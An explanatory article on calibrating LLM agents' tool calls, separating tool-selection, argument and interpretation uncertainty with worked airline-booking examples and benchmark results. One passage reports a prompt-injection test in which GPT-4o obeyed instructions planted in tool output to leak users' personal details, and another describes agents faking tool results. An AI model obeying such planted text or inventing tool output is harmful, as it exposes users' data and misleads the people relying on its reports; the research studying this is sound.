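# Separating tool-selection, parameter-generation and output-interpretation uncertainty in LLM agents

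## What happens when a language model calls a tool, and what is calibration?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM with access to tools, which are ordinary software that can search the web, query a database or change a record. The agent works through a task over several actions instead of replying once. It may pick the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong inputs, or misinterpret what the tool returns.

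Each of these failures has its own kind of uncertainty. Tool-selection uncertainty concerns whether to call a tool and which one. Parameter uncertainty concerns which values to pass to the chosen tool. Interpretation uncertainty concerns what to conclude from the tool's output. The output may also be false or out of date, an error called tool noise that comes from outside the model. The stakes are higher than in a chat. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that a wrong call can transfer money or delete data, possibly irreversibly.

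### One request through the loop

Suppose a customer writes "Please cancel my trip" to an airline's agent. The developer has already supplied a list of tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, each entry in such a list has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a specification of its parameters, the named inputs that the tool accepts. The software includes these entries in the text that the model receives, but not the code behind the tools.

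*τ²-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, has an airline of this sort. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists its 14 tools, among them `get_reservation_details`, `update_reservation_flights` and `cancel_reservation`. The customer can come from the older *τ-bench* (2024), whose invented records include a gold member with three reservations: NO6J03, AIXC49 and HKEG34. "My trip" could be any of them. A careful agent would look up all three, ask the customer which one she means, and only then write something like this:

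```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "arguments": { "reservation_id": "HKEG34" }
}
```

This is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies values for its inputs. Here `reservation_id` is the parameter and HKEG34 is the argument, the value the model supplies for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then generates again from the longer text, producing either another call or an answer to the customer. This loop ends when the model stops calling tools. An action and its output form a step, and the sequence of steps in a run is a trajectory.

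The airline's software may well not catch bad calls. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the rules that a *τ-bench* agent has to follow. An economy ticket booked more than 24 hours ago can be cancelled only if the airline cancelled the flight or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check any of this, so a well-formed call goes through even if it has the wrong reservation code or the ticket doesn't qualify. A developer would therefore like an estimate of the chance of error before the call runs.

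### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers get such estimates from three main sources: the probabilities of the generated tokens, agreement among repeated samples, and confidence that the model states in words. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the same grouping.

Tokens are the words or word fragments in which a model generates text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these:

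$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. If HKEG34 splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole code is their product, 0.68. Products shrink as outputs get longer, so many methods use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. The geometric mean is also not the probability of any particular event, so 0.88 does not necessarily mean an 88% chance of being right.

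Token probabilities take almost no effort to collect when the provider returns them, but providers of strong closed models don't always do so. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message according to which reasoning models do not support them, although the poster obtained some from GPT-5.1.

A developer can measure agreement without access to the model's internals by running the same request several times, with some randomness in the generation, and comparing the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the score as $f^*/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $f^*$ is the number that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten samples name HKEG34, the score is 0.7. This takes ten generations instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still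 scores 1.0.

The third source, the model's own statement of how sure it is, is the easiest to obtain. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do when they talk. These figures were well above the models' actual success rates. The models tested were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and others of that generation, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

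A score can also combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that uses the first decimal digit of the stated confidence. It averages over all ten digits the model could have written, weighting each by its token probability and using the midpoint of the range that digit covers. A model that puts probability 0.6 on the digit 8 and 0.4 on the digit 3 would most likely state a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, but its averaged score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65.

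### Calibration, worked through on ten calls

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the cases where it equals $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. For example, eight in ten calls with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A weak model can have excellent calibration if its confidence scores are low enough to match how often it is correct.

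Take ten cancellation calls, of which six are correct. The agent attached confidence 0.9 to five of them and 0.6 to the other five.

| Confidence | Calls | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

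$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Each bin here holds half the calls, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct call and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower scores are better. In the first group, the four correct calls contribute 0.01 each and the failure contributes 0.81. In the second, the two correct calls contribute 0.16 each and the three failures contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten calls gives a score of 0.225.

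AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks correct cases above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Pairing each of six correct calls with each of four incorrect calls gives 24 pairs. The correct call has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the incorrect call has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

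If every one of the agent's scores is replaced with 0.6, the overall success rate, calibration is perfect and ECE is zero, because exactly 60% of the calls with confidence 0.6 are correct. But these scores can't help anyone decide which calls to hold back for a human, since the six good calls and the four bad ones all get the same score. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general form in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The last row of the table below shows the result of keeping the agent's two groups but correcting their scores, with hindsight, to 0.8 and 0.4.

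| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 0.6 for every call | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Correcting the agent's probabilities fixes its calibration but doesn't change the ranking. The Brier score depends on both, as shown by a 1973 decomposition that Lin and colleagues cite. The agent's score of 0.225 equals 0.025 (the average squared calibration gap) minus 0.04 (the average squared difference between each group's success rate and the overall rate) plus 0.24 (the unavoidable part, which depends only on the 60% success rate). For the constant forecast, the first two terms are zero, because it has no calibration gap and doesn't separate the groups.

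Lin and colleagues note that the value of ECE depends on how many bins the analyst chooses and where the edges fall, and that different choices can change which method ranks first. The text placed before an answer when its token probabilities are read may matter more, though this choice is less visible in published tables. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on four question-answering datasets, keeping every answer fixed and varying only that text. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. Stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so the context determined which source did better. Changing the context moved the measured ECE gap between the two sources by 0.287, while switching to another ECE estimator moved it by at most 0.027. The context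 effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion weights. A claim that one source of confidence is better than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt is reported with it.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how well calibrated the strongest current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also cite OpenAI's evidence from GPT-4 that training on human feedback, which makes models more helpful, made calibration worse. This kind of harm to calibration looks at least partly reversible. CalibSFT, a fine-tuning method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, cut the ECE of a sampling-based score from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar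 ones, though 0.182 is still a large error for an agent that cancels flights.

These measures apply to a single call or a whole run, but good calibration at every step does not guarantee good calibration for the run.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Agreement among samples is harder to measure when answers are free text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but a method that compares strings will count them as disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to address this. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups.

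$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Each $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the sum of their probabilities. To group the answers, a smaller language model checks whether two answers imply each other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues compared its classifications with their own hand labels for 300 generations and found it was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

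In their example, the question is what the capital of France is. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and grouping the answers by meaning doesn't change it. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the first two answers now share a meaning with a combined probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

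Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method with ten samples per question. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for spotting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old. A variant that counts the samples in each group did about as well and can be used when token probabilities are unavailable. The method detects answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but not errors that the model repeats consistently. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, it split answers about a launch date into two groups because some gave the day and others only the year. Tool calls need a different test of sameness, since two calls can look almost alike and do very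 different things.

### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and noise

Two agents can be equally unsure for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a look at the right record can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the task itself, and more training would not remove it. When the customer with three bookings asks to cancel "my trip", the agent's uncertainty about which one she means is aleatoric. Its uncertainty about whether her ticket includes insurance is epistemic.

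There is an exact way to split the two in principle. Imagine many versions of a model, each with different weights $\theta$ and each plausible given the training data. Then

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The left side is the entropy $H$ of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual versions' forecasts, which is the aleatoric part. The last term measures how much those forecasts differ, which is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two versions and two candidate bookings, AIXC49 and HKEG34. If both versions give each booking a probability of 50%, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one version gives AIXC49 a probability of 100% and the other gives HKEG34 a probability of 100%, the averaged forecast is still 50/50, but all the uncertainty is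 epistemic.

However, a company deploys one set of weights, not a collection of plausible alternatives. There are no other versions whose predictions could differ, so the last term is zero and the formula classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model clearly lacks a fact. Lin and colleagues describe substitutes, such as small ensembles of lightly modified models, but these are approximations.

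The distinction is still useful because the right response depends on the kind of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues recommend a clarifying question for ambiguity, and a lookup or a handover for missing knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would have the model abstain when the input is ambiguous. That makes sense for a system that gets one chance to answer, but an agent in conversation with the customer can ask for clarification. Tools also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to tell apart. A stale or faulty result from a booking database looks like irreducible noise when it arrives, yet the agent can often reduce that uncertainty by querying again or checking a second source.

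## Why is confidence in the final answer not enough?

Answer confidence is the probability that an agent's final answer is right. Suppose the airline's agent replies "Your trip is cancelled" with a confidence of 0.7, and is perfectly calibrated. The developer then knows that three in ten such replies are wrong, but not whether the agent tends to cancel when it should have rebooked, cancel the wrong booking, or misread the booking system's response. She would fix each of these errors in a different place.

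### One tool call as a chain of conditional probabilities

Let $h$ be the history, meaning everything in the model's context so far: the request, the tool list and any earlier steps. Given $h$, the model picks a tool $t$, and given the tool it picks arguments $a$. The tool returns an output $o$, which the model does not control. The model then draws a conclusion $c$. The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

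$$p(t,a,o,c \mid h) = p(t \mid h)\; p(a \mid h,t)\; p_{\text{env}}(o \mid h,t,a)\; p(c \mid h,t,a,o)$$

Tool-selection uncertainty is the spread of $p(t \mid h)$, parameter uncertainty is the spread of $p(a \mid h,t)$, and interpretation uncertainty is the spread of $p(c \mid h,t,a,o)$. The factor $p_{\text{env}}$ is a property of the tool and the records behind it. The parts need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on everything before it.

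Taking logarithms and averaging turns the product into a sum, the chain rule of entropy:

$$H(T,A,O,C \mid h) = H(T \mid h) + H(A \mid h,T) + H(O \mid h,T,A) + H(C \mid h,T,A,O)$$

The term $H(A \mid h,T)$ is the average argument entropy across tools, weighted by each tool's probability.

Go back to the customer with three bookings, and suppose the agent has already looked up AIXC49 and HKEG34. It now puts probability 0.9 on `cancel_reservation`, split equally between those two codes, and 0.1 on `get_reservation_details` for NO6J03, the one booking it hasn't seen. In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the two terms are:

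$$H(T \mid h) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

$$H(A \mid h,T) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$$

About two thirds of the 1.37 bits concern the arguments, and the customer could remove most of that by naming the trip. (Once the agent has settled on cancelling, its argument entropy is the full bit. The 0.90 is an average over both tools.)

Another agent might choose among three tools with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, with only one sensible set of arguments for each. Its three possible calls have the same probabilities as before, so the total uncertainty is again 1.37 bits, but all of it is tool-selection uncertainty. Any score computed only from the probabilities of complete calls will be the same for both agents.

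Lin and colleagues, who apply the chain rule across whole runs, explain why adding up only the model's terms, without the tool's, fails to measure how uncertain the agent's actions are. Suppose a lookup returns "refundable" half the time and "non-refundable" the other half, and the agent always cancels after the first and always declines after the second. Given what it has seen, the agent's next action is always certain, so the action terms add up to zero. But the entropy of its action sequence is one bit, because nobody can predict before the run which actions it will take. That uncertainty comes from the tool's output, though not necessarily from tool noise, since even a perfectly accurate database can return results the agent couldn't have predicted.

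None of these terms measures error. Suppose a customer wants to cancel AIXC49, but the agent puts 0.99 on cancelling HKEG34 and 0.01 on cancelling AIXC49. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits, yet it is about to make an expensive mistake by cancelling the wrong booking. If the agent is instead choosing which of three bookings to look up first, and all three are equally likely, its entropy is 1.58 bits, but a lookup can do no harm. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sum of step entropies is well defined but doesn't estimate the chance of success. Anyone using an entropy as a warning has to check it against outcomes first.

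### Two agents with the same success rate

Hypothetical agent A usually picks the right tool but often gives it the wrong values. Hypothetical agent B often picks the wrong tool but usually gives the right values to whichever tool it picks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Right arguments, given the right tool | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Right conclusion, given both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
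| Success | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Success if argument errors halve | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Success if tool errors halve | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Both agents succeed 68.4% of the time, so an answer confidence of 0.684 would be calibrated for either. But halving the argument errors would raise the success rate by almost nine percentage points for Agent A and less than two for Agent B. Agent A might need to confirm the booking code with the customer before it acts, while Agent B might need clearer tool descriptions or fewer overlapping tools.

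Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, trained models to make this distinction by requesting other tools when none on the list fits the task and asking the user when a required value is missing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of faulty calls in a task fell from 50.8% to 14.6%. Because the models learned both responses together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from treating the two problems separately.

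The arithmetic in the table assumes that agents never repair an error, but real agents sometimes do. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared a single chain of actions with a tree search that can backtrack, using a DeepSeek chat model on 200 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built from public web services. Success, defined as using all the tools that a task requires, was 40% with the chain and 55% with the search. The rate at which the model named tools that don't exist rose from 0.56% to 16.87%. Presumably the search could abandon most of its bad branches. Someone who measured only task success would have missed this thirtyfold rise in one kind of error, which matters a good deal if the abandoned branches include calls with real effects.

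### What changes when the agent acts

A wrong call can make a wrong answer look well supported. If the agent looks up booking HKEG34 when the customer meant AIXC49, the booking system returns a real record with a date and fare and no sign of an error. The agent's confidence in its final answer may well rise as a result. Lin and colleagues describe this risk but don't measure it.

Xu and colleagues estimated how much of an agent's apparent success depends on faulty tool calls. They computed the ordinary pass rate of several models, then subtracted the tasks whose result depended on a call that was wrong or made up. The rate fell from 82.6% to 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.7% to 65.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, a drop of 17 to 19 points. GPT-4o was the judge, and its labels for faulty calls matched human labels 92.7% of the time. Ordinary requests would probably produce a smaller gap, because the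 test was built to provoke faulty calls. In 610 of its 958 tasks, Xu and colleagues had hidden a value the agent needed or replaced the right tools with irrelevant ones.

Sometimes an agent skips the tool call and writes a simulated result as if the tool had returned it. The final answer can then read exactly like one based on a real lookup. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure as "tool bypass", alongside wrong tools and malformed arguments.

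Confidence in the final answer also comes too late for many tool calls. For example, `cancel_reservation` takes effect when it runs, before the agent writes its reply. A low confidence score on the reply could be accurate, but the customer would already have lost the seat. A low score on the arguments, computed before the call runs, could be used to block it.

Separate scores need separate answer keys, which take considerable work to make. For tool selection, someone has to decide which tools were acceptable at that point, and there may be several. For arguments, the key lists the right values given the tool. If the tool was wrong, there may be no right values, and the call has to be dropped from the sample or counted as a failure by convention. For interpretation, someone has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the output, even when the output is false. Lin and colleagues note that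 correctness labels for single steps are often unavailable, partly because the value of an action can depend on what happens later. For example, looking up the wrong booking first is harmless if the agent then looks up the right one. A key for the final answer takes much less work, which may be one reason so much of the research scores only that.

The interpretation key matters most when the tool is at fault. Suppose the booking system holds a stale record showing travel insurance that has since lapsed. The agent picks the right tool, gives it the right code and reads the result correctly, but it wrongly tells the customer that she's covered. Token probabilities, repeated samples and internal activations all describe the model, so none of them can expose the stale record. It would help to know how often the tool is wrong. *Tools in the Loop* (2025), a method for question-answering systems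 that use tools, assumes that the tool's entropy is known. That is reasonable for a classifier that reports probabilities but much less so for a booking database. The method also leaves out entropy over the call itself, on the grounds that the tools in its experiments were easy to call.

### Evidence that the parts fail separately

Researchers already sort tool errors along roughly these lines. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by a different group from the Lin and colleagues above, separate tool-selection hallucinations from tool-calling hallucinations. In a selection hallucination the agent confidently chooses a tool that is irrelevant or doesn't exist. In a calling hallucination it fills in parameters wrongly, omits them or invents them. The survey writes the two stages as functions:

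$$T_s = \mathrm{Select}(b_t, p_t, \mathcal{T}_{\text{cand}}), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Call}(b_t, p_t, T_s)$$

Here $b_t$ is the agent's internal representation of the situation, $p_t$ is its plan, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{cand}}$ is the set of candidate tools, and $a_t$ is the finished call. The calling stage takes the selected tool $T_s$ as an input, so the order of conditioning is the same as in the product above.

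Errors can also arise before the agent chooses a tool. When there are many tools, the system first retrieves a shortlist of candidates, and if the right tool isn't on it, the agent can be completely confident in its choice and still be wrong. The survey has no obvious category for misreading a tool's output. The closest is perception hallucinations, but the causes listed there concern faulty sensors and the encoding of images and sound.

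Xu and colleagues had made a similar distinction a year earlier and split each category in two. Selection errors are choosing the wrong tool or repeating a call that has already returned the same result. Usage errors are bad formatting, such as a missing parameter, or invented content. Simple rules catch the formatting errors, but detecting invented content takes a judge who understands the request. Invented content and wrong tools were among the more common errors they observed.

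A taxonomy can separate errors that behave identically, so experiments provide more interesting evidence. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the stages of tool use one at a time. They kept 212 ToolBench tasks whose tools still worked and tested nine models from 2024 or earlier, three from OpenAI and six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

They first removed descriptions from the tool documentation. Removing all of them lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 64.9% to 62.4% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 62.0% to 56.9%. For eight of the nine models, removing only the parameter descriptions lowered the rate more than removing only the descriptions of what the tools do. The difference was 0.5 to 4.7 points, and one task is worth about half a point, so the smallest differences mean little.

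Xiong and colleagues' test of selection and arguments is more informative. They took partial runs that were going well, added one mistaken call and its result, and let the agent continue. The mistake was an irrelevant tool, an empty set of arguments, a wrong parameter name or a wrong value. The table shows the percentage-point drop in task completion for six of the models.

| Model | Wrong tool | No arguments | Wrong parameter name | Wrong value |
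|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

The clearest case is Qwen2.5 72B, which recovered almost completely from a wrong tool and from missing arguments but lost 13 points after a wrong value. The 7B version lost 4.7 points after a wrong tool and 13.6 after a wrong value, so a tenfold increase in size nearly eliminated the loss from a wrong tool but barely reduced the loss from a wrong value. This is probably because a tool called with a wrong value often returns a response that looks fine. Xiong and colleagues write that agents tended to trust such responses and carry on.

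Their summary overstates their results, though. They say that task success drops by more than 12% in most cases of parameter error, but this holds for only 8 of the 27 combinations of model and parameter error. Llama 3.1 8B handled wrong tools no better than wrong values. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, lost between 1.9 and 3.4 points whatever the mistake, so the type of mistake may matter little in today's much stronger models. The wrong tool was also a random one from outside the task, which probably makes selection errors look easier to repair than they are. An agent that has just called a recipe service about a flight has a stronger hint that something is wrong than one that has confused `cancel_reservation` with `update_reservation_flights`. The experiment also measures how well agents recover from each mistake, not how often they make it.

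For the response stage, Xiong and colleagues planted hostile instructions in the tool's output. When instructed to send the user's personal details to the attacker and then finish the task, GPT-4o complied in 86.0% of cases, while its task completion fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%. When instructed to drop the task and do something else, it complied in 26.0% of cases, and completion fell from 78.2% to 49.4%. The leak of personal details therefore caused harm that was almost invisible in the task result. It is weak evidence about interpretation uncertainty, however, because obeying an attacker differs from misreading an untampered result.

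Lin and colleagues cite work in which an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in the final answer can be miscalibrated in different directions, so one correction can't fix both.

### Are the parts too entangled to separate?

A serious objection to this separation is that the line between the parts depends on how the developer built the tools. Arguments exist only relative to a tool, so parameter uncertainty is defined only for a given tool. For example, `reservation_id` is meaningful for `cancel_reservation` but not for a currency converter. If the developer replaced the two airline tools with a single `manage_reservation`, which takes an `action` and a code, the agent in the first example would have no tool-selection uncertainty. Its 1.37 bits would all become parameter uncertainty, although it would do exactly what it did before.

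The split also depends on the order of conditioning. If the call in the same example is factored with arguments first and tool second, the arguments account for all 1.37 bits and selection for none, because the three codes differ and knowing the code identifies the tool. Tool first is the natural order, since the tool determines which parameters exist and models usually write its name first. But the order is a choice, and figures from two systems are comparable only if they use the same order and the same tool list.

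A deeper version of the objection is that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, may settle the tool and the arguments together before writing any part of the call. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence of early commitment in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier based on the model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. They then shifted the activations towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases when the models reasoned first.

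One of their examples shows how a bad decision to call a tool can produce a bad argument. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without pressure to call it, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when pushed towards a call, it reasoned its way to `set_volume` with a volume of 100. It would make little sense to count these as independent selection and argument errors.

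Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool a model called by editing its activations. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations over a few requests that needed it. Just before the model wrote its call, they added the difference between two tools' averages to its activations. This switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs across eight open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. In some models, the arguments then changed to suit the new tool. For example, when Gemma 3 4B was asked for the weather in Tokyo and steered from a weather tool to a search tool, it replaced the argument "Tokyo" with the query "weather in Tokyo".

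I think this fits the conditional picture quite well, even though it looks like entanglement. Wu and colleagues got similar changes just by supplying the new tool's name, so the arguments could have followed from the name without any earlier plan. Their attempts to steer an argument's value directly failed. There is decent evidence that small models lean towards a tool early, but very little that they choose the arguments at the same time.

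Early commitment isn't universal either. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a policy that can act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the policy's reasoning, the probe did about as well as a text-only baseline, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976. The decision did not involve tool calls, so this result doesn't contradict Esakkiraja and colleagues, but it suggests that the timing of commitment varies with the task and the model.

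Conditioning on the history deals with part of the problem. The chain rule holds however strongly the parts depend on each other, because the dependence sits inside $p(a \mid h,t)$. It also shows what happens to uncertainty that the model resolves while reasoning. If $R$ is the reasoning text, then

$$H(T \mid h) = H(T \mid h,R) + I(T;R \mid h)$$

The last term is the part of the tool-selection uncertainty that is resolved during the reasoning, before the model writes the tool name. Suppose the reasoning ends in a decision to cancel in half of all runs and to rebook in the other half, and the model then writes the matching tool name with near certainty. The token probabilities of the name will show almost no uncertainty in any single run, but the uncertainty across runs is one bit. To detect this uncertainty, a developer has to sample the reasoning again for each run.

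Conditioning doesn't identify the cause of an error. Suppose the agent misreads "cancel my trip" as a request to move it, picks `update_reservation_flights` and makes up new dates. The accounting records a selection error because the tool is the first part of the call that is wrong. But better tool descriptions wouldn't help, because the agent had already misread the request. Conditioning also doesn't identify a mistake in an earlier step as the cause, since that mistake becomes part of $h$ and can make every later choice both certain and wrong. To find the cause, a developer has to correct one part by hand, rerun the agent from that point, and check whether the rest is right.

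## How well does a single score for the whole call work?

A developer who only wants to know whether to run a call can score it as a whole. Ye and colleagues compared the main whole-call scores in what they believe is the first such study for tool calls. The score that needs the least compute, which uses only the call's own token probabilities, did at least as well as scores that need ten extra generations.

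### The test and the scores

Ye and colleagues took their requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark in which a model reads a request and a list of tools and writes a call. The Simple set has 400 requests, such as finding the area of a triangle from its base and height, and offers one tool for each. The Multiple set has 200 requests and offers several tools for each, of which the model needs one. The Parallel set has 200 requests, each with one tool that the model has to call several times. The Parallel-Multiple set has 200 requests that each need several calls, and the list includes tools that the request doesn't need. The Irrelevance set has 240 requests, each with a tool that can't help, such as a body-mass calculator for the triangle question, so the model should make no call.

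Ye and colleagues ran eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 12 billion weights. All date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than today's best. For each request, each model wrote one call greedily, taking the most probable token at every position. They graded this call by parsing it into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code by its structure (here a tool name and a set of named arguments), and comparing the tree with the reference answer. They dropped calls that didn't parse, 3.4% on average, because such calls can't run and so can't do harm. For the sampling methods, they drew ten more calls per request at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities.

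The cheapest of the main scores is the greedy negative log-likelihood (G-NLL). It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the greedy call $y$, given the request and tool list $x$:

$$u_{\text{G-NLL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

A call with probability 0.68 scores 0.39, and less probable calls score higher. Predictive entropy averages the same quantity over the $J$ sampled calls, after dividing each by its length $L_j$:

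$$u_{\text{PE}} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j} \log p(y_i^{j} \mid y_{<i}^{j}, x)$$

Semantic entropy uses the formula given earlier, but with groups of equivalent calls instead of groups of answers, and with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In the basic version, two calls are in the same group only if their text is identical.

### What the scores caught

The table gives the AUROC for separating right calls from wrong ones, averaged over the eight models.

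| Requests | G-NLL | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| All four plus Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The combined rows are the most relevant to a deployed agent, which has to use one threshold for all requests. AUROC also compares calls from different sets with each other, so these rows aren't averages of the others. In the last row, Ye and colleagues kept only the Irrelevance requests where the model made a call anyway, between 37 and 215 of the 240 depending on the model. All these calls are wrong, so the 0.78 covers calls the model should never have made, but not cases where it failed to make a call it should have made.

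G-NLL comes first in every row, but its lead on answerable requests is weak evidence that it is better. Ye and colleagues compared it, model by model, with an improved version of semantic entropy described below. G-NLL had the higher median on all ten task sets and combinations, but the difference was statistically significant only on the two that included Irrelevance. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the AUROC of sampling by up to 0.04, and drawing 30 samples increased it by up to 0.03, which was enough to catch up with G-NLL on answerable requests. The main advantage of G-NLL is that it needs very little extra computation.

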